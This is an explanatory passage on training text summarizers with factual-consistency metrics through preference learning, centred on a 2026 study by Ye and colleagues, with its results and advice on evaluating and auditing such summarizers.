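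The best evidence here on training summarizers with factuality metrics comes from rivals to the question-based ones. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) left out question-based metrics because they take a lot of computation and because one of the two datasets lacked a suitable question-generation model. They had each summarizer write two similar summaries of the same text, scored both for similarity to the source and with an entailment check from SummaC, and trained the summarizer to prefer the higher-scoring one.

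Ye and colleagues judged the results with AlignScore, which they had not used in training. Training on one score alone sometimes made a summarizer worse. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model summarizing Reddit posts, training on the entailment score alone lowered the model's average AlignScore from 89.1 to 85.6 in one setting. When they used only pairs on which both scores agreed, the average rose to 90.9. On XSum, the same method raised BART's average from 61.9 to 86.6.

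Part of these gains could be an artefact of AlignScore's weaknesses. But FactCC's scores also rose, and ChatGPT found fewer errors in most categories, so the summaries probably did become more consistent.

Despite this improvement, GPT-4o-mini preferred the new summaries to those from before this training in only 39% to 51% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. It considered informativeness and readability as well as accuracy. Its explanations suggested that the new summaries were more abstract and left out details. A score that measures only consistency doesn't penalise such omissions.

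Ye and colleagues had also tried using a metric's score directly as the reward. Unless both the summarizer and the metric used large models, the summarizer often lost abilities it already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. They never saw this when they trained on preferences between pairs.

Anyone who trains a summarizer on a question-based score should evaluate it with a different method and with human readers, and should track coverage, length and copying as well as consistency. They should repeat the audit after training, because the summarizer's remaining errors will tend to be those the score misses.
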